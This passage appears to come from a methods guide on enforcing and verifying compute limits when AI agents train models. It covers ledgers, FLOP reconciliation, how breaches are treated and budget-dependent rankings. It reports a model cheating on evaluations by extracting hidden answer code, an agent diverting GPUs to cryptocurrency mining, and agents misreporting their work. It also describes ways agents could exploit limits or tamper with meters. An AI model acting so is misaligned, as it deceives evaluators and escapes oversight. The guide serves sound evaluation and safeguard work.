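If preempted jobs were fully refunded, an agent whose job saved a checkpoint just before losing its GPUs would keep the progress without being charged for it. Refunding only the time since the last checkpoint avoids this, but it rewards agents that save rarely. Charging for all the time is simplest, and the evaluator can set a lower rate for preemptible GPUs to make up for the risk of preemption.

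Agents should be credited for compute time lost to crashes they didn't cause. During a second stage of *RSI Arena*, in which each agent had 500 GPU-hours, a storage fault stopped the sessions while jobs continued to accrue charges. Huang and colleagues credited the time back, which raised the combined allowance of the ten agents from 5,000 to 5,051 GPU-hours. Two agents finished at 516 and 522 GPU-hours, and both would seem to have broken the limit without a record of the credits. A credit should therefore be a new ledger entry that gives the reason and leaves the original charge in place.

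The evaluator should decide in advance which failures entitle an agent to get GPU-hours back. Returning GPU-hours alone may not make up for the loss. An agent that can use 16 GPUs at once and has one hour left before the deadline can use at most 16 GPU-hours, however many it gets back. If a fault delays an agent, the evaluator also has to extend the deadline.

### What the agent may see

In most evaluations, the agent should be able to see its remaining budget. *RSI Arena* gave agents a tool that reported it and instructed them to check their budget and deadline regularly. Avanesyan and colleagues state the limits on time, tokens and messages in the instructions. A human researcher would know these numbers, and an agent can't sensibly choose between one long run and five short ones without them.

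The main argument against showing an agent its remaining compute balance is that the agent could time its actions to exploit the enforcement. If it sees that it has one GPU-hour left and knows that the harness checks only at the start of a job, it can launch the longest job allowed and exceed the limit. Checking the full length of the job is a better remedy than hiding the balance, since an agent could also exceed the limit this way by accident. Hiding the balance makes more sense when the evaluation tests whether agents can keep track of their own use.

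The agent should see a read-only copy of the usage record, with separate figures for how much compute it has used, how much its running jobs have reserved and how much is still available. An agent that sees only the amount used will overestimate how much more the harness will allow.

### Test the limit before the evaluation starts

Written rules can differ from what the software does. Bhadra found that one restriction in *GateTruth*, meant to keep agents from reading files outside the design folder, was not in force during the published runs. In *RSI Arena*, the organisers discovered the free memory reservations only when GPU use fell midway through the experiment, and had to change the rules while agents were working.

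Short tests with small limits can find many such problems for a few GPU-hours. An evaluator can set a limit of six minutes instead of ten hours and try the following:

| Test | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Start a job that ignores the warning and launches a second process in the background | Both processes end, and the GPUs are free within the stated delay |
| With 60 GPU-hours on the ledger, request eight GPUs for 7.5 hours, then for 7.6 | The harness admits the first request and rejects the second |
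| Submit two jobs at once that fit the budget separately but not together | The harness admits only one |
| Let a model call or a tool run past the limit | The overshoot stays within the calculated maximum |
| Restart the harness halfway through a job | The balance and the reservation are the same as before |
| Disconnect the harness from the cluster during a job | The scheduler still stops the job on time |
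| Interrupt a job and let the scheduler restart it | The ledger contains both attempts, each of them once |
| Search the sandbox for keys, and try to stop the meter or edit the ledger | The search finds no keys, and both attempts fail |
| Reserve as much memory and storage as possible | Other agents' jobs can still start |
| Use up the whole budget, then begin the final scoring | The scorer tests the last valid submission in full |

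The evaluator should also compare the ledger with the scheduler's records and the model provider's bill after each test, because a meter can stop a job at the right time and still record the wrong amount of use. The stopping tests are worth repeating several times, since the delay varies with the load on the cluster. The evaluator should publish the overshoot with the limit, calculated as the longest delay multiplied by the number of GPUs.

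## Checking afterwards whether the limit was kept

A complete ledger shows whether a run stayed within ten GPU-hours, but not whether it stayed within a limit in FLOPs or whether the hours went into the work the agent reported. To check those, the evaluator has to compare measurements that cover different parts of the run and explain the differences between them.

### Four readings of one run

Imagine that the ten-hour run also has a limit of 10¹⁹ model FLOPs, and that training, data generation and tests all count towards it. The agent trains a four-billion-parameter model in a 16-bit format, and its log lists training runs with 300 million tokens in total. The evaluator might end up with these readings (the figures are invented):

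| Measurement | Reading | FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduler | 9.8 GPU-hours | at most 3.5 × 10¹⁹ |
| Hardware estimate | average OFU of 40% | 1.40 × 10¹⁹ |
| Software counter in the training program | 32 billion FLOPs per token | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| Architecture, by the $6ND$ rule | 24 billion FLOPs per token | 7.2 × 10¹⁸ |

Taken alone, the hardware estimate puts the run 40% over its limit, and the architecture count puts it 28% under. Four steps bring them closer together:

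1. **Compare every count with the ceiling.** None can exceed the 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs that the chip could execute in 9.8 hours, and none does. Since an H100 slows down under sustained load, a count above about three-quarters of the ceiling would also be suspicious.
2. **Compare the software counter with the architecture.** The counter is higher by exactly a third, which points to full activation recomputation. If the training code confirms this, the extra third doesn't count as model FLOPs.
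3. **Take the padding off the hardware estimate.** At 5%, this leaves 1.33 × 10¹⁹. For one family of NVIDIA kernels, the evaluator can calculate the padding almost exactly, because the kernel's name contains the tile sizes. Pedersen and colleagues used these names to predict the executed FLOPs to within 1,000.
4. **Find out when the remaining work happened.** The hardware estimate is still 3.7 × 10¹⁸ above the software counter. According to the log, training took 6.5 hours, and OFU averaged 44% during that time. But it also averaged 33% over the other 3.3 hours, so some program that isn't in the log was multiplying matrices.

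Generating text rarely keeps the Tensor Cores that busy, so an unlogged training run is more likely. If that run also recomputed its activations, a quarter of its operations were repeats, so it adds 2.8 × 10¹⁸ model FLOPs, for a total of 1.00 × 10¹⁹. If the agent was generating data instead, all 3.7 × 10¹⁸ operations count, and the total is 1.09 × 10¹⁹. The list of processes that ran on the machine should show which it was.

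### What a gap in each direction suggests

| Gap | Likely causes |
|---|---|
| Any count above the ceiling | Wrong formula; peak rate for the wrong number format; GPUs missing from the ledger |
| Architecture above hardware | Wrong formula; tokens in the log that the model never processed; training on another machine |
| Hardware above architecture | Padding; recomputation; data generation; tests; unlogged runs |
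| Software below architecture | Custom kernels without a formula; processes outside the counter; frozen weights that the formula treats as trained |
| Software above architecture | Recomputation; attention, which $6ND$ leaves out; tests or data generation in the same process |
| Many GPU-hours, low hardware estimate | Idle time; slow code; work that doesn't use the Tensor Cores |

An architecture count well above the hardware estimate is the easiest gap to interpret. Padding and repeated work only add to what the chip executes, so the hardware estimate should rarely be the lower of the two. When it is, the formula is the first thing to check. Both of the Megatron-LM miscounts described earlier produced a gap in this direction.

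The opposite gap often has an innocent explanation, such as recomputation. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) points out that recomputation affects hardware counters more than MFU.

It is better to compare averages over whole jobs than individual readings. In the 6,144-GPU run described earlier, the job averages of OFU and MFU agreed closely, but Pedersen and colleagues found a moment-to-moment correlation of only 0.72. Agreement between two counts also proves little if both miss the same compute. In the example, the software counter and the architecture count are easy to reconcile, but neither includes the unlogged run.

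A GPU may do work unrelated to training. *Let It Flow* (2025), Alibaba's technical report on its ROME agent, says that the agent diverted GPU capacity to cryptocurrency mining during training and that a cloud firewall gave the first warning. Mining usually relies on integer arithmetic, so it would barely raise OFU, although power draw and ordinary GPU utilization would be high.

### Estimating FLOPs from external signals

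Power draw is also useful when the evaluator can't see the training code at all. A researcher working on the verification of international AI agreements tried to estimate training FLOPs from three signals: electrical power, memory activity and traffic between the GPUs. The test machine had two V100s, an older NVIDIA data-centre GPU. The first version of the estimator was a linear formula,

$$C \approx \frac{E - aM - bV - pt}{e},$$

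where $E$ is the energy used above idling, $M$ the data moved to and from memory, $V$ the data sent between the GPUs and $t$ the duration. The constants $a$, $b$ and $p$ subtract the energy that went into things other than arithmetic, and $e$ is the energy per operation.

The researcher wrote a script that imitates language-model pre-training on random tokens, and ran 88 configurations of it ten times each. The researcher then split the configurations at random 200 times, each time using two-thirds to fit the constants and the rest to test the estimator. The true FLOP counts came from PyTorch's FlopCounterMode.

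| Estimator | Median error on held-out workloads |
|---|---|
| Linear formula, all three signals | 15.1% |
| Linear formula, power only | 12.9% |
| Small neural network, all three signals | 10.4% |

The linear formula became more accurate when it left out memory activity and traffic between the GPUs, which suggests that most of the information comes from power. But the test conditions were favourable, because all the workloads used 16-bit numbers and kept both GPUs busy at least 80% of the time. An agent's session alternates between training, generating text and doing nothing. The error also grows when the measured party adapts to the estimator, and in this case its median rose to about 25%.

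An evaluator who controls the machine can read Tensor Core activity directly, so they don't need this method. It seems more useful for checking a developer who won't show anyone the code.

### Putting the error into the rule

Because every FLOP count has some error, the rule should say what happens when a reading is close to the limit. Let $L$ be the limit and $\varepsilon$ the largest relative error of the measurement in either direction. A reading of $R$ then means that the true use lies between

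$$\frac{R}{1 + \varepsilon} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{R}{1 - \varepsilon}.$$

With a measurement error of up to 10%, a reading of 1.05 times the limit $L$ does not prove a breach, because true use could be anywhere from $0.95L$ to $1.17L$. A reading must be above $1.10L$ to prove a breach, or below $0.90L$ to prove that the run kept to the limit. Readings in between are inconclusive.

The evaluator has to choose who bears the uncertainty in that middle range:

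- If the rule accepts readings up to $1.10L$, no agent that kept to the limit fails the check. But an agent whose use reads 10% too low could get away with 1.22 times the limit.
- If the rule accepts readings only up to $0.90L$, no accepted run exceeded the limit. But an agent whose use reads 10% too high would fail the check after using just 82% of its allowance.

The lenient rule is probably better for comparing agents, because a false accusation ruins a result while a small excess usually changes it only slightly. The strict rule suits a limit set for safety reasons. Under either rule, agents should not be able to treat the margin as extra allowance. If the harness can count FLOPs during the run, it should stop the job when its count reaches $L$, and the evaluator should apply the margin only in the check afterwards.

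The margin depends on how the "10% error" is defined. The V100 estimator's 10.4% is a median error, so half of its estimates are off by more than that. If the errors follow a bell curve, 95% of them are within about 30%, so even an estimate of 1.25 times the limit would not establish a breach.

The evaluator can reduce error that is the same in every run. Before the evaluation, they can train a model with a known FLOP count on the same machine. If the hardware estimate is 5% too high, they can correct later estimates by that amount, at least for similar workloads.

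Little of this is necessary for a limit in GPU-hours, because the ledger is accurate to the second and the margin only has to cover the overshoot.

In the example, the reconciled total was between 1.00 and 1.09 times the limit. With a 10% margin, the evaluator can't call that a breach. If the rules required the agent to log every training run, the missing entry is a separate violation and much easier to prove.

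### Treating a breach

The treatment of rule-breaking runs can matter more than any measurement error. In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that included its time horizon, the length of task (in the time a skilled human needs) that a model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

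| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Discarded | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Successes | over 270 | – |

METR doesn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a capable model, so it was not a neutral compromise. An evaluator who finds that a run exceeded its compute limit faces much the same choice, although the violations here were not about compute.

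Take an agent with five runs. Four kept to the limit and scored 50, 52, 48 and 54. The fifth used 20% too much compute and scored 70. Its last checkpoint within the limit scores 60, a rerun scores 56, and the untrained base model scores 30. (The figures are again invented.)

| Treatment of the fifth run | Agent's mean score |
|---|---|
| Count it as it is | 54.8 |
| Score the last state within the limit | 52.8 |
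| Rerun it | 52.0 |
| Discard it | 51.0 |
| Give it the base model's score | 46.8 |
| Give it zero | 40.8 |

A rival with a mean of 52.5 and no breaches would win under four of these rules and lose under the other two.

**Discarding a run** that exceeds the limit is simple, but such runs are rarely a random sample. They tend to have the longest training or the largest models. An agent could also break the limit on purpose to get rid of a run that is going badly.

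**Scoring the submission zero** removes any reason to cheat. Huang and colleagues told agents that the organisers would check the records after the session and that a submission found cheating would score zero. The penalty seems right for deliberate evasion but too harsh for a job that ran over because the harness was slow to stop it. It also combines how well the agent trains models with whether it follows rules, so the evaluator should report the number of breaches separately. Where the base model already scores well above zero, giving the submission that score is a milder alternative that treats the agent as having achieved nothing.

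If the agent exceeded the limit by accident, the evaluator can **score the last state within the limit**. This requires a copy of the model from before the breach, stored where the agent couldn't change it, and a ledger showing how much compute the agent had used when the copy was saved. The method is slightly unfair to the agent, because the learning rate is still high in the middle of a run, and a checkpoint from then is usually worse than a model from a run planned to end at that point. It also doesn't help if the agent used forbidden resources, such as an outside model, to produce that copy.

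**Repeating the run** makes most sense when the organisers' equipment caused the breach. The new run costs as much as the first and gives the agent a second chance that agents that kept to the rules don't get. To avoid rewarding the breach, the new score should replace the old one even if it is lower. If the agent submitted training code and not just a model, the evaluator can rerun the same code under a working limit, so chance affects the result less.

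Evaluators should choose the rule for handling breaches before seeing any scores, since it's tempting to judge a breach accidental when the result is interesting. If the ranking depends on the rule, they can publish the results under more than one rule, as METR did.

### Records to keep and publish

An agent's own account of its work is not enough for this check. In *RSI Arena*, each agent wrote a description of its final model, and Huang and colleagues compared some of the statements with their records. GLM-5.3 said it had trained on H100s, but the cluster used a different GPU, so anyone who relied on this to convert its hours into FLOPs would have used the wrong peak rate. MiMo-V2.6-Pro gave two different numbers of training examples for the same run. The model that Grok 4.7 uploaded came from job 1693, while its official submission came from job 4204. None of these errors looks like an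 attempt to deceive, but each could make a reconciliation inaccurate.

The evaluator should store the following outside the sandbox:

- the ledger and the scheduler's records, including failed, cancelled and restarted jobs
- the start and end time of every process that used a GPU
- Tensor Core activity, clock frequency and power, at least every 30 seconds
- the training code, settings and number format of each job, as they were when it started
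- the number of tokens that each job trained on, read and generated
- checkpoints with the time, the job number and a checksum that reveals later changes
- the training data, or a checksum and a source for each file
- the agent's full transcript and the bills for its model calls

The training data takes up the most storage space, but keeping it allows checks that nobody planned. Huang and colleagues later searched 88 GB of the agents' files for benchmark questions and concluded that no agent had trained on a test set.

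Most of this is too bulky or sensitive to publish in full. The published report should at least give the limit, the rule for what counts, the FLOP formula, the margin and how breaches are treated. For each run, it should give the four readings, any gap the evaluator couldn't explain, and any credits or breaches.

Evaluation reports should state actual use alongside the allowance. *RSI-Env*, for instance, reports each run's running time and number of tool calls, which readers need because a run may finish before its ten rounds are up. In *RSI Arena*, GPT-6 Astra used 761 of its 1,000 GPU-hours. It reported that the jobs that produced its final model took 8.7 GPU-hours. Nobody reported checking the 8.7 figure, but the scheduler's records should make a check possible because every submission had to name the job that trained it.

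## Comparing results under a compute limit

Once every run has kept to its limit, the evaluator can compare the scores. If agent A beats agent B at ten GPU-hours, agent A got more out of the same allowance. That result alone doesn't show which agent trains better with the same amount of computation or which would achieve more with a larger allowance, and agent B could do better on either.

### Three questions and their designs

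| Question | What is equal | Design | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does best with the same allowance? | Limit, hardware and rules | Give every agent the same limit and score what it submits | Mixes training skill with fast code, planning and persistence |
| Who does best with the same delivered compute? | FLOPs that go into the final model | Rerun each agent's training recipe with the same number of FLOPs | Leaves out engineering skill |
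| What is achievable with more? | Everything except the limit | Run each agent separately at several limits | Expensive; shows nothing beyond the largest limit |

Most benchmarks give agents equal allowances, which suits anyone who plans to give an agent a machine and use whatever it produces. Delivered compute can still differ, and in *Singularity-Bench* it differed more than twofold between agents given the same twelve hours.

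To compare agents at equal delivered compute, the evaluator needs their training code and must retrain them. The evaluator trains each recipe on enough tokens to reach the same number of FLOPs, and stretches or shortens its learning-rate schedule to match. Comparing existing runs with similar delivered compute avoids retraining, but those agents may differ in other ways that affect the result.

For the third question, agents should know their limit from the start. A ten-hour run's progress after two hours is a poor substitute for the result of a two-hour run, because an agent with ten hours may sensibly spend the first two on reading and small tests.

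### How much of the allowance agents use

Many agents in PostTrainBench stopped long before their ten hours were up. Rank and colleagues report that Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Codex typically finished within two to three hours. They also varied how much two OpenAI models reasoned, and the averages were well below the limit at every setting:

| Model and reasoning effort | Average time used | Score (%) |
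|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max, low | 3 h 44 min | 15.5 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max, medium | 4 h 3 min | 19.7 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max, high | 5 h 29 min | 17.2 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, medium | 53 min | 13.8 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, high | 1 h 39 min | 17.8 |

For comparison, the untrained base models scored 7.5%, and the versions that their developers had turned into assistants scored 51.1%.

Rank and colleagues also tried a limit of 20 hours but dropped it because agents often stopped before even 10. So raising the limit doesn't show what an agent could achieve with more compute if the agent can decide that it has finished. The evaluator would have to start further attempts or prompt the agent to continue.

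It isn't clear how much the unused hours would have helped. Among agents that ran in the same software, those that worked longer tended to score higher, and Rank and colleagues suggest that encouraging agents to use all their time could improve results. But this trend is across different models, and the better ones may also be more persistent. GPT-5.1 Codex Max worked longest at high effort but scored lower than at medium effort. Rank and colleagues think it scored lower because it used almost twice as many tokens and had to condense its conversation history more often.

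The blogger joelbkr argues in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* that benchmark scores can significantly understate what AI systems would achieve with enough labour, and gives agents stopping early in PostTrainBench as an example. The objection is fair if the scores are read as a maximum. But if they are read as a measure of what agents do with ten hours, it seems right to include early stopping, since a user would be left with the same unfinished work.

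In the first stage, the ten agents in *RSI Arena* used 6,905 of their combined 10,000 GPU-hours and spent $1,050 of their $3,000 budget for model calls. The table shows what each achieved. "Progress" measures how far the agent closed the gap between the base model and NVIDIA's own assistant version of it on each of 12 benchmarks, and the table gives the median. The rating comes from people who compared answers without knowing which model wrote them, and Huang and colleagues adjusted it for answer length and formatting. NVIDIA's version is rated 1,094.

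| Agent | GPU-hours used | Model calls | Progress | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 761 | $288 | 76% | 1,095 |
| Grok 4.7 | 303 | $299 | 47% | 1,038 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 974 | $53 | 42% | 1,025 |
| GLM-5.3 | 932 | $45 | 52% | 1,024 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 613 | $16 | 57% | 1,002 |
| Kimi K3 | 666 | $51 | 35% | 982 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19 | $7 | 41% | 981 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 1,000 | $127 | 45% | 938 |
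| Step 5 Preview | 637 | $49 | 32% | 934 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 999 | $116 | 41% | 887 |

Gemini 3.8 Flash stopped after twelve hours, when its model had answered 59 of the 60 questions on its own test correctly. It had used 19 GPU-hours, yet people rated its model above those of Muse Spark 1.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which had each used about 1,000 GPU-hours. Across all ten agents, the rank correlation with GPU-hours was −0.21 for human rating and −0.01 for benchmark progress, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. With only ten agents, a correlation has to exceed about 0.65 in either direction to be distinguishable from chance.

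Compute may still have made a difference. The agents chose how much to use, so the correlation compares ten different agents rather than the same agent at different compute levels. The ratings reflect style as well as skill. On the benchmarks, Gemini's model was level with DeepSeek's and slightly behind Muse's. DeepSeek's model gave very short answers, with a median of 61 tokens. In the second stage, when the agents received people's votes on their models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash lengthened its model's answers to a median of 508 tokens and narrowed the gap to NVIDIA's version from 207 points to 35.

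Gemini's 43-point lead over Muse is also small. On this scale, people are expected to prefer the higher model 64% of the time when it leads by 100 points, and about 56% of the time when it leads by 43. With 795 votes spread over eleven models, this lead could easily be due to chance.

Some of the GPU-hours in the table never affected the submitted model. GPT-6 Astra submitted its final model at hour 43 of 144. It kept training but never replaced that model. Muse Spark 1.3 did the same at hour 56. To learn whether compute helps, an evaluator would need to vary the allowance for the same agent, or at least use delivered compute instead of the total.

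### How much of the use was necessary

*ComputeWise* (Pakhomov, Pakhomova et al., 2026) examines how much of an agent's GPU time goes into work needed for its answer. It uses a simulated GPU that replays recorded training runs, so an eight-hour job still takes eight hours and returns the numbers from the original run. Each of the nine tasks has a known answer, and most have a stated rule for which evidence is necessary, so each job can be classified as needed or not.

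Over 148 runs by eight models, agents used 52% of their GPU time for work the answer needed and 22% for work it didn't. The GPUs were idle for the other 26%. In one task, the agent has to choose among nine optimizers and adopt one only if it is fast enough and reaches a lower error than the existing one. Eight of the nine can be ruled out within half an hour. In one run, Opus 5.5 trained all of them to the end, for a total of fifty training runs. Its answer was correct but took 19 hours, compared with four for a careful schedule. The GPUs were busy 93% of the time, so the run would have looked efficient if judged by utilization alone.

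Another task shows that the same training can take very different amounts of GPU time. Opus 5.5 ran the same 16 training jobs in each of three attempts and gave a supported answer each time. The fastest attempt held four GPUs for 1.74 hours and the slowest held them for 3.68 hours. The slowest took longer mostly because of slow data preparation and a two-hour gap between two batches of jobs. Under a limit of eight GPU-hours, the fastest attempt would have finished but the slowest would not.

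The percentages don't estimate how much agents usually waste, because Pakhomov and colleagues kept only tasks on which waste persisted after simple remedies, and no agent worked on physical GPUs. One remedy, telling two models to keep every GPU busy, almost eliminated the time GPUs sat idle while a job was ready to start, but the share of unneeded work rose from 21% to 26%. Another remedy, a job scheduler, raised it to 25%. Evaluators who reward high utilization may therefore get more computation without better answers.

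One harness makes the agent first write a plan that states what each job is for and which early results would make other jobs unnecessary. A program then starts and stops the jobs. The harness removed 82% of the extra time across five models, although Pakhomov and colleagues had tuned it on the same nine tasks.

### How rankings change with the budget

The best-known example is RE-Bench from 2024, which compared agents with human experts on open-ended machine-learning research. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead. With 32 hours, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent. An evaluator who tested only one budget could have reported either side as clearly better, depending on which budget they chose.

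The models are two years old, so the crossing point is weak evidence about current agents, but it shows why evaluators need to look for one. METR's expenditure horizon expresses such a crossing point in money. Even in 2024, the agents kept improving with more attempts. joelbkr recalls that people expected the scores to level off, but the curve never quite flattened as more data came in.

In PostTrainBench, Rank and colleagues found that average scores reached about 10% to 12% with a one-hour limit. Opus 4.5 stopped improving at around five hours, while GPT-5.1 Codex Max kept improving up to ten hours. Ten hours may be too short for harder tasks. In *InnovatorBench*, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that agents built on models such as GPT-5 and Claude 4 needed over eleven hours to reach their best results.

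Bespoke Labs designed *AutoResearchExam*, a set of 29 machine-learning research tasks, to measure progress throughout a 24-hour period instead of only at the end. The rankings depended on which part of the 24 hours counted, and Bespoke Labs takes this as an argument against using a single time budget.

Two benchmarks named FrontierML appeared in the autumn of 2026, and they handle budgets differently. The company Induction Labs published one in October. According to EconoTimes' *Larger Budgets Lift Scores for Some AI Models* (2026), agents have twelve hours on a machine without a GPU and $10, $50 or $200 for compute and data. The benchmark has 21 tasks and scores results on tests that the agents don't see.

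| Agent | $10 | $50 | $200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.4 | 52.4 | 58.8 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 25.5 | – | 29.6 |

Opus 5.5 gained about three points for each doubling of the budget, both from $10 to $50 and from $50 to $200, with no sign of a plateau. Kimi K3.1 Pro gained about one point per doubling, so Opus's lead grew from 20 points to 29. EconoTimes gives no error range, so Kimi's gain in particular may be partly noise.

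The other FrontierML comes from the startup Synthetic Sciences. Agents have twelve hours in a virtual laboratory with H100s for each of 25 research problems, and must work out how to measure their own progress. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest average score, 0.523, ahead of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. None of the five models reached the high-performance level on any problem. Because the benchmark uses a single time limit, these scores don't show whether more time would have helped.

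Rankings don't always depend on the budget. Prime Intellect had models work on the NanoGPT speedrun and compared their best runs at equal time, number of experiments and number of output tokens. Fable and Opus 5 led in all three comparisons, and the models ranked in nearly the same order by time as by experiments. The number of experiments alone therefore can't explain the best models' lead, although Prime Intellect warns that the benchmark is very noisy.

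### What token limits hide

The evidence is stronger for inference compute budgets. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK's AI Security Institute gave agents between a few million and over 100 million tokens per task. About 8% of its short cybersecurity tasks could be solved only with at least ten million tokens. On one longer exercise, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens.

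Fixed limits affect the longest tasks most, since the number of tokens an agent needs rises with the time a skilled person would take. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the strongest models complete AISI's cybersecurity tasks 80% of the time when the tasks are roughly two hours long. Raising the limit to 50 million tokens increased that length to roughly 14 hours.

Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so the limit also affected the apparent rate of progress. For models released over the past year, the trend in task length was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, which would shorten the doubling time by more than a third. But on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget. AISI suggests that the gains are largest where agents can check their own work, for instance by running code.

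These results are about how much agents can think and act, not how much compute they have for training another model. A limit of ten GPU-hours could plausibly understate what newer agents can do in the same way, since it would cut off long training projects first, but these results don't show that it does, and the size of any effect can't be inferred from token budgets. When an evaluation has both kinds of limit, its results reflect whichever runs out first. For example, Grok 4.7's result in *RSI Arena* reflects its $300 for model calls, which ran out long before its GPU-hours did.

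### One budget or a curve

AISI recommends that evaluators report a curve of scores across different budgets, especially if performance may still be rising. Comparing these curves shows the budgets at which one system overtakes another, and each curve shows whether the score at the highest budget is close to a maximum or only a lower bound.

A single budget is simple to explain, gives one number per agent, and costs less than a curve. Evaluations that involve training can be expensive even without a curve. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* gives the example of The Well, a benchmark of physics simulations. Testing one new architecture takes 80 training runs of twelve hours each, or 960 H100-hours, and costs about $2,400.

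Plotting scores against time limits takes much less additional compute when the added limits are shorter than the original. Three full repetitions of PostTrainBench's 28 ten-hour runs take up to 840 GPU-hours per agent. Adding limits of 5, 2.5 and 1.25 hours would bring the total to 1,575, and the total would stay below twice the original however many times the evaluator halved the limit. Adding limits of 20 and 40 hours instead would bring it to 5,880. Evaluators can therefore use shorter runs to check whether scores are still rising at ten hours with relatively little extra compute, but these runs can't show where scores stop rising.

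Having the evaluator fix a single budget in advance also prevents selective reporting. Suppose two agents are equally good and chance decides which one leads at each of four budgets. Each agent has a 1 − (1/2)⁴, or 94%, chance of leading at one or more of them, so a developer who can choose which budget to advertise will nearly always find one where its agent wins. Publishing all four results removes this advantage, because a given agent would lead at all four only 6% of the time.

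One way to summarise a curve in a single number is to take the area under it, but the result depends on the scale of the horizontal axis. If the axis is linear in hours, the last twelve hours of a 24-hour curve get half the weight. On a logarithmic axis, where each doubling of time takes up the same space, they get only as much weight as the step from three hours to six. An agent that makes quick early progress therefore does better on the logarithmic axis.

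A reasonable compromise is to name one budget in advance for the headline result, and also to run the evaluation at a quarter of that budget and, if there is money, at a larger one. The evaluator should publish every result and how much of each budget the agents used. If models keep improving, the evaluator can add larger budgets and retain the old one for continuity. AISI is trying to identify "minimum informative budgets" by checking when more compute no longer lets a model solve harder tasks.

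### Equal tuning

When researchers compare training methods, matching the compute of the final runs doesn't correct for unequal tuning. The best of many attempts with one method looks better than a single attempt with another, even if the methods are equally good.

Suppose that a method's score varies with its settings according to a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that the researcher keeps the best of $k$ random settings. On average, the best score is above the method's mean by

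| Settings tried | 1 | 5 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected advantage | 0 | 1.2$\sigma$ | 1.5$\sigma$ | 2.2$\sigma$ |

A new method with fifty attempts would therefore beat an equally good old method with one attempt by 2.2$\sigma$. With fifty attempts against ten, the advantage is still about 0.7$\sigma$. Giving both methods the same number of attempts removes this bias, but each also needs a range of settings that suits it. If the researcher searches only learning rates that suit the new method, the old one can't reach its best result however many attempts it gets.

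Wen, Hall, Ma and Liang (2025) examined this problem in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*. Earlier papers had claimed that new optimizers train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the usual choice. A speed-up here is the ratio

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{\text{compute that the old method needs to reach a given error}}{\text{compute that the new method needs}}.$$

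Wen and colleagues carefully tuned ten optimizers, including AdamW, for models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. The best of the newer optimizers, such as Muon, were faster than AdamW, but by less than many had claimed. They were about 1.4 times as fast for the smallest models and about 1.1 times as fast for the largest, so the compute saving fell from about 29% to 9%. Extrapolating either figure to much larger models would be risky, but the trend suggests that a method can save less compute at scale than it does in a small experiment.

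The ranking of two optimizers can reverse during a run as the learning rate falls, so a fair comparison uses their results at the end of runs planned for the same length.

### Repeated seeds

A seed is the number that determines a training run's random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. Two runs with different seeds give different results even if everything else is the same. If two methods have $n$ runs each and their results vary with standard deviations $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

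$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}{n}}.$$

A difference of less than about two standard errors could well be chance, and with very few runs it should be larger still. The same calculation applies to agents. In PostTrainBench, Opus 4.6 came first with 23.2% and a standard deviation of 1.8 points, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with 21.6% and 1.1 points, each over three runs. The difference of 1.6 points has a standard error of 1.2, so it isn't clear which agent is better. To detect a difference that small reliably, Rank and colleagues would need about 14 runs of each agent. (The usual rule is $16\sigma^2/\delta^2$ runs each for a true difference of $\delta$, which gives an 80% chance of detecting it.)

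Using the same seeds for both methods can reduce the number of runs needed. If seeds that are lucky for one method tend to be lucky for the other, part of the luck cancels out when the researcher subtracts one result from the other. With a correlation of 0.9 between paired results, a tenth as many runs gives the same precision. In the speedrun tests by Prime Intellect, several models found that comparing two recipes on a shared seed was much less noisy, and they redesigned their screening of ideas to use such comparisons. Shared seeds are less useful when the two recipes have different architectures, because the same seed then doesn't produce the same initial weights. A change that does better on one seed also needs to be tested on new seeds.

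The researcher should decide in advance how many seeds to run or when to look at the results, because adding seeds until the preferred method is ahead makes a false positive much more likely. Pakhomov and colleagues include a task on this problem, in which the agent must find which of three optimizers gives the lowest error or conclude that 49 recorded runs are too few to tell. Their procedure tests at three points fixed in advance, corrects for looking more than once, and stops at the second point, after 24 runs. Of 48 plans agents wrote with the harness's help, 27 included such interim tests, while 17 attempts ran all 49 and took about twice as long as necessary.

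### Equal hardware and software

Even when researchers compare two methods by FLOPs, they need to run both on the same type of machine to find out whether the method that uses fewer FLOPs also takes less time. An optimizer that needs 10% fewer steps but takes 20% longer per step is a worse choice for most users. Two of the *ComputeWise* tasks therefore reject any optimizer set-up that takes more than 20% longer to train than the baseline, regardless of the error it reaches.

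Software can affect results as much as the chip does. Pakhomov and colleagues checked their recorded results by repeating 39 evaluations on real GPUs. They used the scores to decide which ways of compressing a language model's memory of earlier text lowered accuracy by less than two points. With the original version of PyTorch, 38 of the 39 scores were within 1.6 points of the recorded ones and the decision was the same, but it changed with a newer version.

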